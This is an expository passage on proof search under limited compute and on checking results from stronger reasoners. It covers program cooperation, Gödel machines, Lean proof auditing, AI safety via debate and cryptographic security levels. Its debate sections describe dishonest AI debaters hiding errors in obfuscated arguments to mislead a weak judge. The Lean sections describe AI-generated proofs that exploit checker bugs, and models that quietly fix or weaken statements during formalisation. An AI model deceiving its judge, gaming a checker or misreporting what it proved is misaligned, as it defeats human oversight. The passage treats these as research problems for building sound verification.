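For example, if k is 10¹², g is about 6 million, while k takes only 40 binary digits to write. The proof avoids the endless regress because T can be used to reason directly about T's own proofs, without following one FairBot's search inside the other's.

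Critch proved that the two programs can differ in their code and in their limits, provided each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof that the other will.

### The cost of that cooperation

The theorem guarantees that a proof exists within the limit but gives no practical way to find it. The simplest version of FairBot tries every string in order. With 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁶⁸² years. If a deadline cut the searches short, both FairBots would defect by default.

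Nobody knows exactly how large k has to be, either. Levine (2026) lists this as an open problem in *Math for AI safety* and suggests starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, then recording the smallest k at which they cooperate.

Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs tried the known proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. The difficulty is finding a suitable proof for an opponent the programmer did not anticipate. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two FairBots with a heuristic prover could cooperate on an ordinary computer, and ask how much their code could differ before they stopped cooperating.

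Another way to save compute is to shorten the proof. *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* uses a lemma by James Payor and a different rule for cooperating. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy, meaning that if the group's cooperation has a proof, the group will cooperate. The argument is short:

1. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy by definition.
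2. So a proof that the group cooperates gives a proof that it is trustworthy.
3. By the programs' rule, a proof of trustworthiness makes them all cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if the group's cooperation has a proof, the group cooperates. This proves that the group is trustworthy, so all the programs cooperate.

The formal proof takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 using Löb's theorem. If the same reduction shortened a 1,000-character proof to a third of its length, a blind search would still have about 10⁵⁶⁶ strings to try.

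People can also work out what such programs would do without running them. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used Lean to prove the outcomes of many pairings, because the searches are impractical to run. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines of Lean over about two months.

Critch and colleagues left open what FairBot does against its mirror image, but the question can be settled in the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues use. In that system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that its opponent cooperates, yet its opponent would defect, which is a contradiction. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and its mirror image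 cooperates, whatever the value of k.

Some pairings remain unsettled because proving that a search fails can require a longer proof than the search allows. Consider a program that looks for a proof, at most k characters long, that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. Such a proof would prove something false, so none exists and the program defects. The statement "this program defects" is therefore true but has no proof within k characters. FairBot may face the same obstacle when its opponent cooperates only because a search has failed. Whether FairBot can find the proof it needs then depends on an open question about proof lengths.

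### Replacing the proof with a simulation or a prediction

A program can also choose its action by running its opponent's code. Two programs that always simulate each other would never stop, so Caspar Oesterheld proposed one that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, some simulation eventually cooperates without running another simulation, and every program above it copies that action. If ε is 0.05, a chain of simulations contains 20 programs on average, but the program also cooperates 5 per cent of the time with opponents that always defect.

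*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) notes that this method works even on a large neural network, though it may be impossible to prove anything about the network's behaviour. With three players, however, each program has to simulate two others. At ε = 0.05, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the simulations multiply and may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by using random numbers to fix the simulation depth in advance. They also prove that unless the players share a source of random numbers, simulation cannot achieve every outcome that comparing source code can.

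Language models can predict what a program will do without running it or proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategies' names and comments removed, and 84 per cent with every name in the code scrambled. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. The method is fast, but a program that relied on it would sometimes cooperate with an opponent that defects, which FairBot is guaranteed not to do.

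### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) applies proof search to the decision of whether a program should rewrite itself. A Gödel machine starts with ordinary code for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. The machine's axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and a numerical measure of success that accounts for the computing resources used.

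The search looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making that rewrite now gives a higher expected score than leaving the code alone. When the search finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which can change any part of the code, including the proof search. Until then, the machine keeps running its existing code.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for better rewrites. A proof that switching now is better therefore accounts for rewrites it might find later, so the machine never accepts a quick gain that is provably worse than waiting under its axioms. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite with such a proof globally optimal, though this holds only relative to the axioms and the measure of success.

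The main objection is that the machine may not find a proof in time. Schmidhuber acknowledges that a machine with limited resources cannot benefit from an improvement unless it can prove, within those limits, that the improvement is useful. The machine uses a form of Levin's universal search to test programs that write proofs. This helps when a short program can write a long proof, but not when every program that writes the proof is long.

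The required theorem is also very demanding. The machine has to prove that switching to new code will improve its expected score over the rest of its run, after allowing for everything it might otherwise have done. Proving that the new code runs twice as fast is not enough. Schmidhuber argues that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, humans can't do much either. But engineers routinely adopt changes after testing them, without proof that they will help.

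Most of the recent systems inspired by the idea also rely on tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) calls the proof requirement impractical and replaces it with experimental evidence. Its coding agents modify their own code, and the system keeps an archive of the resulting versions, any of which can be modified further. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, that chooses which agents to develop by estimating how productive all their descendants will be.

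Test results are much easier to get than proofs, but they can mislead. If a new version solves 60 of 100 test problems and the old one solved 50, the standard error of the difference is about 7 problems, so the improvement could easily be luck.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues for bringing proofs back now that verification tools and language models have improved. Amin proposes that every change a system makes to itself must come with a proof, so that people can still prove properties of the system as it changes. Proving that a change preserves a particular property is usually a more modest goal than proving that it is the best available choice.

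### Logical induction

A program that can't wait for a proof could act on a probability instead. But ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* (2016) that probabilities consistent with all the rules of logic must give every provable statement a probability of 1. For example, a long enough calculation would settle whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is 7, so the probability that it is 7 must already be 0 or 1, even though 1/10 is much more sensible for someone who can't do the calculation.

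*Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises it over time. It works like a market in which each statement has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the day's price is the probability. Meanwhile, a separate process gradually proves theorems.

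The algorithm must satisfy one condition, the logical induction criterion. Roughly, no trading strategy that a program can carry out in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

Suppose the market prices a statement at 40 cents and its negation at 50 cents. A trader can buy both for 90 cents, and together they are certain to be worth $1. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader's profits would grow without limit, so in the long run the prices of a statement and its negation must add up to $1. Similarly, suppose one in ten of a long series of digits is a 7, but the price of "this digit is a 7" stays at 20 cents. A trader who sells these shares makes an average of 10 cents on each. If no fast method predicts the digits better, the price has to approach 10 cents.

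The price of every provable statement approaches $1, and that of every disprovable one approaches $0. Prices also come to reflect any pattern that a program can write down in polynomial time, often long before the slower process proves the individual cases. Levine suggests that a program facing an unfamiliar opponent could use the price of "this opponent cooperates" in cases where FairBot could only use its default.

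The guarantees hold only in the long run. The criterion rules out unlimited profits, but traders can make only a finite amount in the first million days, so a market could set absurd prices for that long and still satisfy the criterion.

No program can calculate, for each statement, a day by which its price in logical induction will be within 10 cents of its final value. Someone with such a program could use the prices on those days to separate all provable statements of arithmetic from all disprovable ones, which is known to be impossible. Logical induction therefore gives no useful bound on the error of a particular price on a particular day. The published algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

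### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often estimate quantities they can't calculate exactly by treating events as independent until they find a reason not to. For example, they can estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, below a billion. A number near n is prime with probability about 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. If the primality of n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln n)². Adding this up for all n below a billion gives an estimate of 2.59 million pairs.

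But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter, because neither n nor n + 2 is divisible by 3 for one number in three, whereas independence would give four in nine. Each further prime gives a smaller correction.

| Divisibility taken into account | Estimated pairs below a billion |
|---|---|
| none | 2.59 million |
| by 2 | 5.19 million |
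| by 2 and 3 | 3.89 million |
| by 2, 3 and 5 | 3.65 million |
| by all primes | 3.43 million |

The actual number is 3,424,506, so the last estimate is extremely accurate. But the first correction made the estimate worse, moving it from 24 per cent too low to 52 per cent too high. A valid new argument can therefore move an estimate further from the truth, whereas later discoveries can't invalidate a valid proof.

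Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out to turn this kind of reasoning into a general method. Their proposed heuristic estimator would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return an estimate that it could revise given another argument. It would base its estimates on the structure of the problem rather than on experiments or random samples.

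Their main open problem is whether any such estimator can handle all the arguments that seem intuitively valid without also accepting spurious ones. The simple version they describe is inadequate.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a unified theory of heuristic arguments as a goal not yet reached. It cites successful informal uses, such as Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam's 1971 argument that Fermat's last theorem was probably true, made more than 20 years before Andrew Wiles proved it. But it reports little earlier work on the rules that such arguments should follow. Without those rules, a program that had to act could use a heuristic estimate but would have no general way to tell how far to trust it.

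### Trusting a stronger reasoner

A program might instead hand the decision to a better reasoner, such as an improved version of itself. It then has to decide whether to trust a system whose choices it can't work out in advance. Arbital calls reasoning about such a system *Vingean reflection*. The builders of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, or they would have been as good at chess as it was. But they understood how it searched, so they had good reason to believe it would choose moves that helped it win. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares ask how a self-improving system could reason as reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

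One approach is to prove something general about the successor's actions without working out what they will be. Suppose the successor acts only after proving that an action is safe. The original program could then approve the successor by proving that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

If both programs use the same proof system, the original has to prove, for every action, that "if this action has a proof of safety, it is safe". By Löb's theorem, the system would then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The original therefore can't give this approval if its proof system proves only true statements.

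A program can give this approval to a successor that uses a weaker proof system. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* describes a series of programs, numbered from 0 upwards, whose axioms let each one approve those with lower numbers. Program 7 can approve program 6 but not a copy of itself. Each successor is therefore weaker than the last, and at most seven handovers after program 7, control reaches program 0, which can approve none of the others.

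*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead changes the rules of reasoning so that Löb's theorem no longer applies. But FairBot's cooperation depends on that theorem, and it is not yet known whether programs using the new rules would cooperate.

These proposals also deal with certainty, whereas a real program would have to rely on probabilities and limited compute. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* left both extensions open. The probabilistic case was still difficult in November 2025, when *Comparing Payor & Löb* tried to turn Payor's lemma into a general decision method. The Payor and Löb versions are no longer equivalent when probabilities replace proofs.

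Logical induction offers a partial answer. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, report that a logical inductor comes to strongly trust its own reasoning while avoiding the usual paradoxes of self-reference. But this is again a long-run guarantee, so it can't establish that a program is right to trust a particular successor by a particular deadline.

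## Checking a result and reading a failed search

Someone who receives a result from a stronger reasoner doesn't have to trust that reasoner if the result comes with a certificate. But many searches end with no result, and others end with an argument that no program can check, such as a safety case for a large piece of software.

### Auditing a proof in Lean

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This precaution is sensible because a search that keeps whatever Lean accepts will also keep a proof that exploits a bug, even if nobody meant to cheat.

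Its advice and the checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* combine into five steps:

1. Get the whole project, including the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, and rebuild it. Make sure that the build includes the file with the main theorem.
2. Print the list of axioms that the theorem depends on. It should contain nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms: propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound.
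3. Run a separate program that sends the stored proof through Lean's kernel again. The kernel is the small part of Lean that decides whether each step is valid.
4. Write the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Then use a tool called Comparator, which builds the project in isolation, to confirm that the project proves exactly that statement.
5. Read the statement and decide whether it expresses the intended theorem.

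Suppose someone claims to have proved in Lean that 2 + 2 = 5. Different tricks require different checks:

| How the false proof works | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| It contains "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing step | the list of axioms |
| It adds an axiom that 2 + 2 = 5 | the list of axioms |
| It adds the theorem without sending it to the kernel | replaying the stored proof |
| It changes the definition of "+" | comparison with the trusted statement |
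| It exploits a bug in the kernel | a second, independently written kernel |

Some legitimate proofs also rely on Lean trusting the output of compiled code. The list of axioms then includes Lean.trustCompiler, and the external checkers can't verify that output.

Kernels can have bugs. IT之家's *黎曼猜想真被 Claude 证明了？* (2026) notes that some past versions of Lean 4 had bugs that let invalid proofs through. The usual defence is to run several kernels, because a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language (Hindustan Times, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*). If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presented the first complete alternative to Lean 4's own kernel. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20 to 50 per cent longer than the original. Lean (2026) lists several others and runs a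 site where anyone can submit one.

### Very large certificates

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a problem about colouring whole numbers red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

The certificate for the possible case is just the colouring, which fits into 978 bytes. The certificate for the impossible case has to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, and it takes up about 200 terabytes, roughly 200 billion times as much. Heule and colleagues checked it by computer and published a 68-gigabyte version, which takes less storage but more computing to check, because the full proof has to be rebuilt from it.

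Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026, was much smaller but still far too long for a person to check. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. It also reports that when Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, checked the proof, all the files compiled without errors and the main theorems used only the three standard axioms. Two independent checkers accepted the proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three minutes. The search had taken Alpöge and Claude about six weeks.

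The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the checkers they used, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The communities also ran the checks on an exported copy that contained no executable code. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that someone rebuilt the project on an isolated machine and got a byte-for-byte identical 61.5-gigabyte proof file.

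The statement was easier to trust because Alpöge hadn't written it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's formal version of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit this proof. Sutherland also used the proof to derive a statement known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. That derivation would probably have failed if the formal statement had been too weak.

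Alpöge expected others to simplify the proof massively, according to the letter quoted by thezvi. A version of about 76,000 lines soon followed, about 230 times shorter than the original. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that the mathematicians who produced it confirmed that it was correct. The first proof that a search finds can therefore be far longer than the shortest one.

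### Correct but not yet understood

A checker confirms that a theorem follows from the axioms, but doesn't explain why. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto quoted by ENTER.CO, called the 17-million-line proof very likely correct but said no human understood it yet. The Fields medallist James Maynard made the same point in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge has said that he had not mastered some of the mathematics Claude used.

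The certificate doesn't set out the ideas behind the proof in readable form. This hardly matters to someone who only needs the theorem, and thousands of results that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true" now hold without that condition. But adapting the method to another problem requires understanding those ideas. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, published a draft explanation of the methods within days.

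The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president told the BBC that the institute had written these rules before the era of AI and had not decided whether to award the prize.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning. Moalla and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave h1 research conjectures that other people had translated into Lean. h1 found very short disproofs of several because the translations were wrong.

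One was a version of the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002–2003. The conjecture states that a three-dimensional space is equivalent to a three-dimensional sphere if it is finite in extent, has no edge, and every loop in it can shrink to a point. The Lean version lacked a hypothesis. Without the condition on loops, for example, a three-dimensional doughnut would be a counterexample. The maintainers of the collection have since corrected most of the faulty statements that h1 exposed.

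A missing hypothesis makes a statement too strong and often false, while an extra one can make it too weak. If a theorem about n accidentally assumes that n is both even and odd, Lean will accept a trivial proof, because no such n exists. Other errors that weaken a statement can be harder to spot. According to IT之家, an October 2026 article in *Science* found that the AI-generated Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had weakened the original English statement.

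Searching many statements makes this worse, because misstated ones are often the easiest to settle. Suppose a collection contains 200 open conjectures, ten of them misstated. If a program settles eight of the ten and only four of the other 190, two thirds of its results will be about misstated conjectures, even though 95 per cent of the collection was stated correctly. An unexpectedly short proof or disproof of a famous problem is a good reason to reread the statement.

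A related problem is that a translator may repair a written proof while translating it into Lean. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) altered problems and their proofs, then asked seven models to translate them. In one example, a proof correctly goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14. If the altered proof has 2x = 16 instead, a faithful translation should include the error so that Lean can reject it. But when the change was in the proof, the models mostly restored the original or filled in the removed reasoning.

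In the tests, every model translated each of the 2,637 alterations once. If Lean accepts such a translation, the formal theorem is true, but the written proof may still be wrong. To check the written proof, a reader has to compare it with the translation step by step.

### What different failures show

A search that finds no proof can still establish something, depending on how it ended:

| How the search ended | What it establishes |
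|---|---|
| A complete method had nothing new to derive | no proof exists from these axioms |
| The program finished a level without a proof | no proof exists up to that depth |
| The budget ran out | nothing about whether a proof exists |
| An incomplete method stopped | nothing about whether a proof exists |

Suppose the axioms are "Tweety is a bird" and "every bird flies", and the goal is "Tweety swims". A resolution prover adds "Tweety does not swim" and derives "Tweety flies". It can then derive nothing new, so the set of clauses is called saturated. If the method is complete, the goal doesn't follow from the axioms.

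This result can have a certificate too. A world containing only Tweety, who is a bird, flies and doesn't swim, satisfies both axioms but not the goal. Anyone can check that in a moment without trusting the prover.

Exhausting a level without finding a refutation rules out only refutations of that depth or less. On the earlier chain of 20 statements, four rounds of level saturation find no refutation, but the fifth finds one.

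A timeout shows only that a program reached its limit before finishing. When Sutherland ran a third independent checker, lean4lean, on the Riemann proof, five of the 175,187 files hit a limit on the number of computing steps. All five passed when the checker ran again with a higher limit.

A timeout can still change the estimated odds that a conjecture is provable if there are records of similar problems. Suppose 80 of 100 comparable conjectures are provable and the prover normally proves 60 of them within the limit. Of the 40 that time out, 20 are provable, so a timeout lowers the chance that a new conjecture is provable from 80 to 50 per cent. This estimate holds only if the new problem is like the old ones.

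The easiest mistake is to treat an incomplete method that has stopped as if it had saturated the clauses. Take these four:

1. P or Q
2. not P or Q
3. P or not Q
4. not P or not Q

The four clauses contradict each other, because clauses 1 and 2 give Q while clauses 3 and 4 give "not Q". But some programs save time with unit resolution, which allows a step only if one of the two clauses is a single statement. None of the four is, so the program stops at once without deriving anything. Its output then looks the same as it would after saturation, unless the program reports that its method was incomplete.

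Anyone reporting a failed search should state why it stopped, what limits it ran under, and whether any setting removed axioms, discarded clauses or blocked inferences.

### Letting a weak judge check a long computation

Many results have no certificate that a program can check. A person may have to judge an AI system's plan, research or large software change when the work behind it was far more than the person could repeat. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes that two AI systems argue about the answer in short statements, and a human then decides which gave the most true and useful information.

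Suppose Alice claims that a computation of about a billion steps ends in "yes", and Bob disagrees. The judge can check only one step. The debate then goes like this:

1. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through.
2. If her claim about the whole computation is false, her account of at least one half must be false too. Bob chooses that half.
3. They repeat this with the half that Bob chose.
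4. After 30 rounds, only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

Planning programs can use the same halving to save memory, as described earlier. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge limited to polynomial time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE if the debaters play optimally.

A debate can split the work unevenly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI system that writes a large software change and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The argument narrows to one library call and then to which version of the library is in use, which a human can look up without reading the rest of the code.

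### Obfuscated arguments

The halving works only if Bob can tell which half is wrong. In the example he can run the whole computation himself, but an opponent with limited compute may be unable to find the error.

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported this problem in their 2020 post *Debate update*, which they wrote after testing debates between people. They fixed several other weaknesses in the rules, but a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for this, according to the summary in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*.

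Factoring shows how this can happen. Let N be a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests show that N is composite but do not reveal its factors. Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime. She divides the possible factors up to the square root of N into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a factor.

Alice and Bob both know that exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false, but finding it would amount to making progress on factoring N, which is infeasible at this size. If Bob has to challenge one claim, his chance of picking the false one is about 1 in 1,000. In this case the judge could run the fast test instead, but most complicated arguments have no such test.

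If the judge sided with Bob whenever he insisted that there was an error somewhere, a dishonest Bob could defeat every correct argument. Bob's failure to find an error doesn't support Alice either, because his search was incomplete.

The debate rules in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoid obfuscation by giving up the step-by-step narrowing. An honest debater with limited compute can always win under these rules, but the debaters must write out the full argument in a form a human could judge. For software, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works.

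### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol still narrows the debate but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob wins if neither of them can find a flaw.

In the factoring example, Bob can give each of Alice's 1,000 claims a 99.9 per cent probability of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't point to a probability that is badly wrong. Yet together these probabilities imply one false claim on average, which fits Bob's view that N is not prime. Alice now has to show that Bob's doubts are unreasonable, instead of Bob having to find the error.

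Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, the estimator, can always produce probabilities that Alice, the prover, can't distinguish from the truth, without using much more computation than she does. An honest estimator therefore wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is obfuscated. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't have a large effect on the main claim.

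Requiring stability rules out some correct arguments. Suppose Alice is honest and her proof needs all 1,000 of its steps. If Bob lowers the probability of each step by a tenth of a percentage point, his doubts could add up to one false step, as in the factoring example. Alice then loses even though she is right, unless the debate can settle probabilities more precisely than that. An argument that the software works because it passed most of 1,000 varied tests is much less sensitive to small doubts.

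This makes the protocol err towards rejecting good arguments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the safer mistake. It also suggests that long mathematical proofs are better suited to Lean, where a checker can confirm every step so that doubt doesn't accumulate.

The main theorem covers questions for which the correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that someone with access to human judgement could check within a time limit. Many questions about provability don't meet this condition. If a conjecture doesn't follow from the axioms, there may be no short proof that it doesn't, so when a proof search times out, a debate can't generally settle whether the conjecture is provable.

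The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a working system can be trained. Its proof constructs Bob by playing a fixed Alice repeatedly against herself, which shows that a suitable Bob exists for each Alice. Training would have to find such a Bob while Alice was changing too.

According to the paper's July 2026 version, an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. That definition limited changes in conditional probabilities (the probability of one claim given others), when it should have limited changes in the probability of each claim alone. Three of the paper's six authors found and fixed the mistake.

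### What the debate experiments tested

In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, two programs argued about the identity of a handwritten digit by revealing six pixels of its image to a judge, which saw no others. The judge, a simple classifier, identified 88.9 per cent of the digits correctly with debate and 59.4 per cent when it saw six random pixels.

Later experiments used reading comprehension questions about stories that the judge couldn't read in full. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that human judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates between language models and found that human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate.

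Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks the same year, with language models as judges. Debate again did better than a single adviser. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but that comparison gave mixed results on tasks such as mathematics, where everyone had the same information.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call these and similar results positive signs, but the experiments provide little evidence about arguments whose flaws neither side can find. A debater who can quote a hidden passage can easily expose a lie, while Bob has no easy way to do so in the factoring example.

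## Setting a limit in advance

Certificates and debates help people judge a result after a search, but regulators and engineers often want a guarantee before the search starts. The simplest guarantee to write down is a cap on computation.

If examining a possibility takes at least one operation, a program with a limit of 10²⁵ operations can examine at most 10²⁵ possibilities. Suppose it has to find a random 128-bit key and can learn about the key only by testing guesses. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, so its chance of success is at most one in 34 trillion. No program with this limit can do better, because every untested key is equally likely.

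Most problems have structure that a program can use to avoid trying every possibility. Factoring an 862-bit number by trying every possible divisor up to its square root would mean testing about 10¹³⁰ numbers, which far exceeds a cap of 10²⁵ operations. Eric Lu of the company Cognition still factored such a number in September 2026. A cap prevents a program from solving a problem only if no much better method exists, and for most problems nobody can prove that.

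### Security as a search cost

Cryptographers rate a system by how many operations the best known attack takes. A security level of n bits means about 2ⁿ operations. RSA, a widely used system for encryption and digital signatures, relies on the difficulty of factoring the large number in its public key. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, gives an 862-bit key a security level of 74 bits, or about 2 × 10²² operations.

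The number field sieve takes less computation than trying every divisor. It looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored. For N = 91, both 10² and 3² leave 9. So 91 divides 10² − 3², which equals (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. For a large N, the program has to build such a pair from billions of smaller relations.

Lu used this known method. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that the factorization took about 4,900 GPU-days, which cost about $414,000. AI coding agents helped adapt the software to GPUs, and the practical cost of the longest stage fell about tenfold. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, using idle GPUs.

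By the standard formula for the sieve's running time, factoring an 896-bit number takes about 2.6 times as much work as factoring an 862-bit one. A 2,048-bit key takes about 90 billion times as much work as the 862-bit number, which would cost about $37 quadrillion at Lu's prices. The two records came from better engineering and more hardware, and factoring 2,048-bit keys is still far from feasible.

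That estimate assumes that an attacker has to factor the key. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria showed that forging signatures sometimes takes much less work. Their attacker first needs temporary access to a service that applies the private key to any number submitted, without the usual padding (fixed data added before signing). After enough queries, the attacker can forge signatures without the service. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the operations required:

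| Key length (bits) | Previous best attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2⁸⁰ | 2⁶⁵ |
| 2,048 | 2¹¹² | 2⁹⁰ |
| 3,072 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰⁵ |
| 4,096 | 2¹⁴⁴ | 2¹¹⁹ |

The researchers' 1,024-bit attack took about 1,380 core-years, compared with an estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years for factoring the key, according to Хакер's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026). They wrote the code without AI and built on a 2007 variant of the sieve. They consider the attack impractical against common signature schemes, which use padding.

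In November, AI agents from Google DeepMind, working with researchers from the same two institutions, weakened the protection that padding gives. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that they cut the computation needed for the best known attack on 1,024-bit signatures by a factor of 1,600 when the attacker controls about half or more of the signed block.

A security level can also fall by a large fraction at once. In July 2026, Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack that halves the effective key size of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Halving a key size reduces the work of a search to its square root, so a search of 2¹²⁸ keys would become one of 2⁶⁴, about 18 billion billion times smaller.

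Other attacks are faster only in theory. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, for the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards designed to resist quantum computers. The algorithm is faster than existing attacks only at key sizes far beyond those in use, and it is much slower at practical sizes (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*). An outside review group estimated that breaking today's systems this way would take at least a 302-digit number of operations (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

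The same group expects the attack to improve. NIST (2026), the US agency that issues the standards, remains confident in them but has called on cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections. All these security levels are based on the best published attack, and nobody has proved that an attack requiring less computation doesn't exist.

### A better guess instead of a longer search

A puzzle about the curves used in much of today's web encryption shows how little a budget can matter. In the late 1990s, the US National Security Agency supplied the seeds, the numbers that determine these curves, without explaining where the seeds came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds to find curves with a hidden weakness.

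The leading theory was that the agency had made the seeds by hashing (scrambling by a fixed procedure) English sentences. In 2023, Valsorda offered a reward for recovering the sentences and described the task as password cracking in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*. Weis had also spent years looking for an explanation and requested government records, according to *Claude разгадал 25-летнюю загадку АНБ и обнаружил источник секретных чисел* (2026).

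An internal Claude model solved the puzzle in under half an hour, as Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026). Nobody had told the model about the sentence theory. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) describes how it proceeded:

1. It guessed that the original program had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and compared the seeds with 34 combinations of such generators.
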